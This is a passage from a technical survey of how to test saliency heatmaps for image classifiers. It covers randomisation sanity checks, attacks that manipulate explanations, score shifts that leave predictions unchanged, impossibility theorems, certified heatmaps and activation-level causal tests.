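The theory of the most robust possible heatmap also favours the second reading. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026) consider classifiers whose gradient at each training image is a multiple of that image. They prove that, with a limit on the constant terms, no linear approximation at that image can have a larger ℓ2 margin. The most robust map in this sense reproduces the whole image, including the background. For an ℓ∞ attacker and a linear score without a constant, the margin is |w · x| / ‖w‖₁, which is largest when all the weight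 is on the brightest pixel, so the most robust map would show only that pixel. The form of the map therefore depends on the norm that limits the attacker, and neither map identifies the evidence for the class.

A heatmap can even be improved without changing the classifier's decisions. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that the gradients of a standard classifier can take any form without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same quantity to every class score can change the gradients but not the softmax probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores. If the quantity is c‖x‖₂²/2, the gradient of each score gains the term cx. With a large enough c, every heatmap becomes a near-perfect copy of its image and the alignment α(x) approaches its maximum, but every label, probability and input margin stays the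 same. This method cannot improve a heatmap of the lead, because the lead is a difference between scores and the added term cancels in its gradient.

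## Checking that a heatmap reflects the model

A heatmap can look convincing and still contain little information about the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared several heatmap methods with an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no classifier, yet its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A map that traces a bird's outline is therefore no evidence that the network recognised the bird by its outline. A heatmap that reflects the network should at least change when the network changes.

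### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps depend on what a network has learned. They made a heatmap of an image on a trained network, replaced learned weights with random values, and made the heatmap again. A method that gives the same map both times can't be showing what the network learned, because random weights contain nothing learned from data. They randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output back towards the input, and also one layer at a time. They ran the test on Inception v3 trained on ImageNet and on small networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

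Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers of the model had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. Neither it nor guided backpropagation changed much, however many layers had random weights. This result agrees with the earlier conclusion that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the signs were included, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline persists because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, or by its difference from a baseline, which carries the image's pattern into the heatmap whatever the weights are. The network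 determines the signs, which aren't visible when the heatmap shows only absolute values.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95% of the training images. Such a network has memorised its training set and can only guess on new images. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken the resulting heatmap for a sensible explanation.

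#### Problems with the test

The result depends on the measure of similarity. Grad-CAM passed under rank correlation, but under the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches, its maps on Inception v3 were among those that changed least, along with those from the two guided methods.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a more basic problem with SSIM. One of its factors is

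(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that drew random dots would get an almost perfect result. Plain gradients of deep networks resemble noise, so the test favours them for a reason unrelated to their accuracy.

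Randomising only the top layers leaves part of the model intact, so an accurate heatmap should not change completely. If the first 12 layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it either, and the map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues saw this when they randomised everything after layer 12 of VGG-16. The outline of a fish remained important, and the lake and grass remained unimportant. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry activations past a randomised layer, and the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were clearly correlated.

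Another test compared the heatmaps with how the output changed when parts of the image were covered. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better than the gradient methods on this test, although the gradient methods had done better under randomisation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected to the choice of task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network responds to the strokes. A trained network should respond to them too, so two correct maps can look alike. Yona and Greenfeld therefore deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete. On a complete digit, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. It had seemed insensitive to the model partly because the original task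 allowed little difference between the two networks.

Researchers still use the test, but with more caution. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings. The test is particularly relevant to *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), because that paper's method can produce maps that resemble the output of an edge detector. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the regions selected before and after randomising every parameter of the network had an average overlap of only 4.2% of their combined area. Randomising every parameter answers the objection about intact layers, but a map of pure noise would still pass the test.

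### Small changes that keep the prediction

Noise fails a different test, which asks whether the map stays much the same when the image changes slightly and the label does not. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for the worst such change. For a heatmap I(x), they searched for the δ that maximises

D(I(x), I(x + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and an unchanged label,

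where D measures the difference between two maps. One version of the attack lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest, another moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third concentrates the map in a region the attacker chooses. With a budget of 8/255, the third version moved the bright area of a trailer-truck picture to a cloud above the truck. The network still labelled the picture correctly.

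They ran the first two versions of the attack on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly. The heatmaps came from plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which scores contributions by comparing each activation with its value for a reference image. The attacks greatly altered all three kinds of heatmap, though Integrated Gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

Random changes are more relevant to ordinary diagnosis, where nobody is tampering with the explanation. When Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered each pixel value by 8/255, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the map changed much less. An analyst can therefore trust a broad bright region more than a list of individual pixels.

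The curvature of the score explains the instability. A small change δ to the image changes the gradient by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of how fast each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. In a linear classifier H is zero, so every image has the same gradient map and no attack can alter it. In a deep network, thousands of small changes can add up to a large change in the gradient's direction, much as they add up in an attack on the label.

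An image with an unstable heatmap isn't necessarily vulnerable to attack. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that changed the map fastest and the direction that changed the class score fastest, and found that it tended to be a right angle. Unrelated directions in a space with 3,072 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle, so the result suggests that the two kinds of fragility are largely separate. They also point out that the gradient map is correct both before and after the image is changed. The map measures the network's sensitivity at one exact point, and that sensitivity differs between the original image and the changed one.

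#### Choosing the heatmap in advance

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, made heatmaps match a target picture. Their search minimises

‖h(x′) − t‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where h is the heatmap, t the target, g the network's output and γ a weight. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output steady. In one example, a picture of a dog received the heatmap of a cat. In another, the heatmap became a line of text announcing that someone had manipulated it.

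The method worked for six kinds of heatmap on VGG-16, with 100 ImageNet pictures for each. Every picture kept its label, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Results were comparable on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, so Dombrowski and colleagues temporarily replaced each ReLU with a smooth approximation called softplus,

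softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz)),

and then tested the finished picture on the original network. A larger β makes the bend at zero sharper.

All images with the same output lie on a surface in pixel space, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. For the softplus network, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that the direction of the gradient changes by at most β · C · d over a distance d along the surface, where C depends on the weights. Lowering β therefore limits how much the heatmap can be manipulated. Heatmaps of manipulated images computed with β around 1 largely matched the originals, and attacks aimed directly at these smoothed heatmaps were less effective.

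Repairing a heatmap by smoothing can make it less reliable for diagnosing vulnerability, because the smoothed map describes a smoothed copy of the network. An attacker faces the original network, whose gradients and input margins can be different.

#### A one-step attack

Both of these attacks need the network's gradients and many steps. In *EXIAA*, Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025) altered explanations in a single step using only the network's predictions and heatmaps. If a network labels a picture "dog" and gives "cat" the second-highest probability, the attacker takes a picture that the network confidently labels "cat", finds the pixels with the highest scores in its heatmap, and blends their values faintly into the dog picture at the same positions.

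The test used ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, with pictures from 500 ImageNet classes. The table gives results for a blend of 6% cat and 94% dog at the highest-scoring tenth of the positively scored values. The change is the sum of the absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the total of the original map. DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT over several reference images.

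| Network | Heatmap | Change under the attack | Change under Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Gradient | 61.3% | 52.2% |
| ResNet-18 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 52.8% | 49.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | DeepLIFT SHAP | 109.3% | 56.3% |

The model's confidence in its original label changed by about 2 percentage points on average under the attack and by less than 1 under noise. On the transformer, the attack clearly damaged the heatmaps more than noise did. On ResNet-18 it did only slightly more damage overall, and for DeepLIFT SHAP it did less damage than noise whenever the attacker blended in only the top 1% or 5% of values. Much of the attack's apparent success on ResNet-18 is therefore ordinary instability in the heatmaps.

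The measure also mixes changes in the overall size of a heatmap's values with changes in which pixels stand out. If every value fell by half, the change would be 50%, although the same pixels would still stand out. A comparison of pixel rankings, like the one Ghorbani and colleagues made, would separate the two.

### Removing the marked pixels

A stable heatmap that depends on the weights can still mark pixels that have little effect on the output. The usual check is to delete pixels in order of their scores, highest first, and record how quickly the model's confidence falls. If the map is accurate, confidence should fall faster than it would from deleting the same number of random pixels. An insertion test instead starts from a blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first.

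Deleting pixels produces images unlike any in the training data, so the classifier may fail because of the holes rather than the missing evidence. For example, in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) computed gradient and guided-backpropagation maps at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 and got nearly the same grid-like pattern for every picture. The pattern was useless for locating objects, but deleting the pixels it marked made confidence drop steeply, because a regular grid of holes damages any picture.

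Replacing a region with a blurred copy of itself, as Binder and colleagues did in their occlusion test, keeps the image closer to a natural one. A more thorough solution is to train a network on masked images, so that masked test images resemble its training data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes one such method, remove and retrain, from Hooker and colleagues. It masks the highest-scoring share of pixels in the data, trains a new network on the result, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained on images with the same share of pixels masked at random. The comparison of input gradients on SVHN described earlier used the same idea.

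A test that removes the marked pixels and retrains the network can reject a correct heatmap. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value and the original network uses only the left-hand one. A correct heatmap marks that pixel, but a network retrained without it learns to use the right-hand one and loses no accuracy, so the heatmap appears to be wrong. The test measures whether the marked pixels contain information that is missing elsewhere, on average over a dataset, so it can't confirm the heatmap of one vulnerable image on one trained network.

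Deletion also makes a much larger change than an adversarial attack. A measure called infidelity, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* credits to Yeh and colleagues, can use changes of any size. For heatmap values φ and a random change I, it is the average of

(I · φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])².

The first term is the fall in the output that the heatmap predicts, and the bracket is the fall that occurs. The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of sensitivity and contribution has a lead of 2x₁ − 10x₂, with x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0. Brightening the second pixel by 0.1 lowers the lead by 1. The gradient map, (2, −10), predicts exactly this fall, but the contribution map, (1.8, 0), predicts none. An analyst studying vulnerability would choose changes as small as the attacker's budget, and would also check whether changing only the marked pixels lowers the lead more than changing the same number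 of other pixels.

### Changing the heatmap without changing the predictions

These checks treat the heatmap as something that the classifier's behaviour determines. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, derived the score shift described earlier, which breaks this link by adding the same function g to the score of every class:

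f̃ᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) + g(x).

The softmax probability of class i is then

exp(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ + g) = exp(g) · exp(fᵢ) / [exp(g) · Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)] = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

which is the probability it had before. The gradient changes, however:

∇f̃ᵢ(x) = ∇fᵢ(x) + ∇g(x).

Since g can be any function, the second term can be too. Setting g(x) = (t − ∇fᵢ(x₀)) · x gives an image x₀ a chosen heatmap t for class i, because the gradient of fᵢ cancels at x₀ and leaves t.

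This can matter even in a network that nobody has tampered with. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which does not depend on g, so training places no direct constraint on the part of the gradient that comes from g. Neither the gradient of the loss nor the gradient of the lead is affected by g, which is another reason to base heatmaps of vulnerable inputs on the lead.

The same reasoning applies to deletion tests. If an analyst records the fall in a single class score, part of the fall may come from g. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead.

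They also asked why gradient maps of ordinary networks look sensible when nothing seems to require it. One can read each class score as describing, apart from a constant, how likely the network considers an image among images of that class. The gradient then points towards more typical images of the class. On CIFAR-100, training a ResNet-18 so that this implicit description matched the data better gave clearer and more informative gradient maps, and making the match worse had the opposite effect. A clear map of a cat may therefore reflect what the network has learned about how cats look, including features it doesn't use to tell cats from dogs.

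*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) describes a related manipulation, in which someone retrains a network so that its outputs stay the same on the surface that natural images form in pixel space, but its gradients change in directions that leave that surface. This changes the gradients of the lead as well as those of single scores. An attacker can move off the surface, so these gradients describe real behaviour, and changing them can also change the input margins. Unlike the score shift, which changes the heatmap but not the vulnerability, this retraining can change both without affecting accuracy on natural images.

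### Limits on what a heatmap can reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns methods that satisfy completeness and are linear. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. The theorem also assumes that the possible models are varied enough, for instance that they can be made of many linear pieces.

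Under these conditions, any value a method gives to a feature is compatible with any local behaviour of the model in response to that feature. An analyst who has only the attribution value can therefore do no better than guess whether raising the feature would raise or lower the output.

Integrated Gradients can give a pixel the same value on two networks that respond to small changes in opposite ways. Suppose an image has a single pixel, with brightness 0.8, and the baseline is 0. On network A, the score rises steadily from 0 to 0.4 as the brightness goes from 0 to 0.8. On network B, the score rises from 0 to 0.6 at a brightness of 0.7, then falls to 0.4 at 0.8. Integrated Gradients gives the pixel a value of 0.4 on both networks, because the value depends only on the difference between the scores at the two endpoints. But an attacker who wants to lower the score should darken the pixel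 slightly on network A and brighten it on network B.

The theorem does not cover plain gradients, because they are not complete. They give the local slope by definition, though only very close to the image. An analyst can also still change the pixel and observe the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises the theorem as a proof that no method can have every desirable property, which is broader than what the theorem establishes.

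Correlated features are a further problem, even in simple models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot represent some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features, while scores for groups can. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so a score for an ear may be meaningful where separate scores for its pixels are not. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, that equally good models can depend on different features. If one such model relies more on the first of two pixels and another relies more on the second, no single ranking of the two pixels can be faithful to both models. An explanation of why an image is vulnerable on one particular network doesn't need to be stable across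 models, since the image may be resistant on another.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows what the correct heatmap for an ordinary photograph looks like, so researchers build tasks that a network can solve in only one way. Yona and Greenfeld added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to MNIST pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. On the same picture, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second.

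They ran a similar test on pairs of small ImageNet pictures placed side by side. One picture in each pair came from one of five classes that determined the label, such as espresso, and the other came from an irrelevant class, such as baboon. After further training, a ResNet-18 labelled about 77% of the pairs correctly. In the published examples, both kinds of map for this network had positive values only on the espresso. The maps for a random network and for the ResNet-18 before the extra training had positive values on both pictures. Guided backpropagation can therefore show what a network uses when the alternatives are far apart in the image, even though it failed the original randomisation test.

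Anani and colleagues used a grid of four photographs from different classes and measured how much of the heatmap for one class fell on the correct photograph, where chance would place a quarter of it. The correct photograph is known, but the network was not trained on grids and could respond to a cue for the class in one of the other photographs. Researchers can remove that doubt by planting a cue and first confirming that the model uses it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a test of this kind by Bastings and colleagues for text classifiers. They add a word that gives away the label, verify that the trained model depends on it, and check whether the heatmap ranks it near the top.

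These cues are all large, separate and visible, unlike the fragile patterns that attacks often exploit. A method that can tell an espresso from a baboon could still fail to tell a cat's visible fur from a faint pattern within it.

### Certified heatmaps

One defense against attacks on heatmaps is to provably limit how much an attack can change the map. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, compute heatmaps for many noisy copies of an image, set the highest-scoring pixels in each map to 1 and the rest to 0, and average the results. They then prove a lower bound on how many of the top K pixels in the average map stay in the top K after any change to the image within a fixed ℓ2 distance.

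Suppose K is 100, and the 60th-highest value exceeds the 140th by so much that no permitted change can reverse their order. Then at least 60 of the original top 100 pixels stay in the top 100. If only pixels originally ranked 101 to 139 enter, at most 39 can enter, so at most 39 leave. If any pixel originally ranked 140 or lower enters, the original top 60 all still rank above it, so they are in the top 100 too.

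The bound takes a lot of computation. With the usual 50 noisy copies, sampling error made the bound worthless, so Levine and colleagues used 8,192. They also observed that standard adversarial training did not make heatmaps robust, so the clear heatmaps of adversarially trained models need the stability check as much as any others.

Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately. They make heatmaps of 100 noisy copies and ask how often a pixel is among the top K% of scores. If the pixel is almost always in or almost always out, it gets a certificate as important or unimportant. Otherwise the method abstains. The guarantee holds for any change with an ℓ2 length below

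R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, τ is the probability that a pixel has to exceed, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.15 × 0.67, or about 0.10.

They compared 12 heatmap methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and ViT-B/16. At the level of input pixels, almost no pixels in the maps from plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation could be certified. Layer-wise relevance propagation and RISE did best overall. RISE covers random parts of the picture and averages the masks, weighting each by how confident the model remains. The grid-like maps described above were among the easiest to certify, so stability alone did not guarantee quality.

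A radius of 0.10 is very small for pictures of this size. Changing all 150,528 values by 1/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 length of about 1.5, fifteen times the radius, and the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues could change every value by 8/255. The certificate also applies to the averaged map, not to the map of the original image. Anani and colleagues used only photographs that two of the networks classified with high confidence, which probably excludes many of the vulnerable images an analyst would most want to explain.

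### Reporting what a heatmap assumes

Another reply is to state more precisely what each heatmap measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey, argues that every method makes assumptions and that many apparent failures come from not stating them. It cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of that disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. The survey recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, with the same baseline and units, before treating a disagreement as a fault in either.

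Its checklist has ten items:

| Part | What a study should report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the display alters the values; the baseline |
| The method | How the method treats an absent feature; the path or sampling scheme; the mathematical properties it satisfies; the number of samples and the uncertainty |
| The evidence | A randomisation check; at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability; the known failures that could apply |

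Several of these items would answer questions that the studies of attacked images left open, such as which label each map explained and whether the map was rescaled for display.

Researchers using the checklist still have to judge the checks themselves. The survey cites Tomsett and colleagues, who found that popular measures of faithfulness often rank methods in different orders. A researcher could therefore try several measures, report only the most favourable one and still satisfy the checklist. In work on vulnerable inputs, reporting each image's lead, gradient norm before rescaling and estimated input margin would also help readers compare the maps of vulnerable and resistant images on the same model.

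### From pixels to internal causes

Suppose a picture of a cat is vulnerable to attack, and a gradient map of the "cat" score minus the "dog" score is bright on one ear. The bright area disappears when the network's weights are randomized but remains when faint noise is added to the picture. Shifting the values of the ear's pixels by 8/255 changes the predicted label, while shifting the same number of pixels elsewhere by that amount does not. The analyst can then conclude that, for this network and near this picture, the difference between the two scores is especially sensitive to the ear.

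A heatmap that highlights an ear does not establish that the attack works because the network stops detecting the ear. The map does not show which pattern the network found in those pixels. Even a channel whose activation falls sharply during the attack may have no influence on the label.

Testing the claim requires changing the activation itself. Suppose a channel that responds to ears has an activation of 3.0 on the clean picture and 1.0 on the attacked one, and the lead falls from 0.6 to −0.4. The analyst then reruns the network on the attacked picture with this channel set back to 3.0. If the lead returns to 0.5, the drop in the channel's activation accounts for most of the attack's effect on this picture. If the lead rises only to −0.35, the channel changed along with the label but did little to cause the error.

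The reverse experiment runs the clean picture with the channel set to 1.0. The two experiments can disagree. If either of two channels is enough to support "cat" and the attack suppresses both, restoring one repairs the label, but suppressing one in the clean picture doesn't change it. Altered activations can also form combinations that no image produces, the same problem as with deleted pixels. Changing unrelated channels by the same amount would show how much of the effect comes from the disturbance alone.

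Explaining why the clean picture was vulnerable requires a further test. If the reason is that the network responds only weakly to this cat's ear, then strengthening that response should increase the input margin, the size of the smallest successful change. To check this, the analyst can raise the channel's activation by a fixed amount, hold that adjustment in place, and attack the picture again. If the margin does not increase, the weak response was not what made the picture vulnerable.
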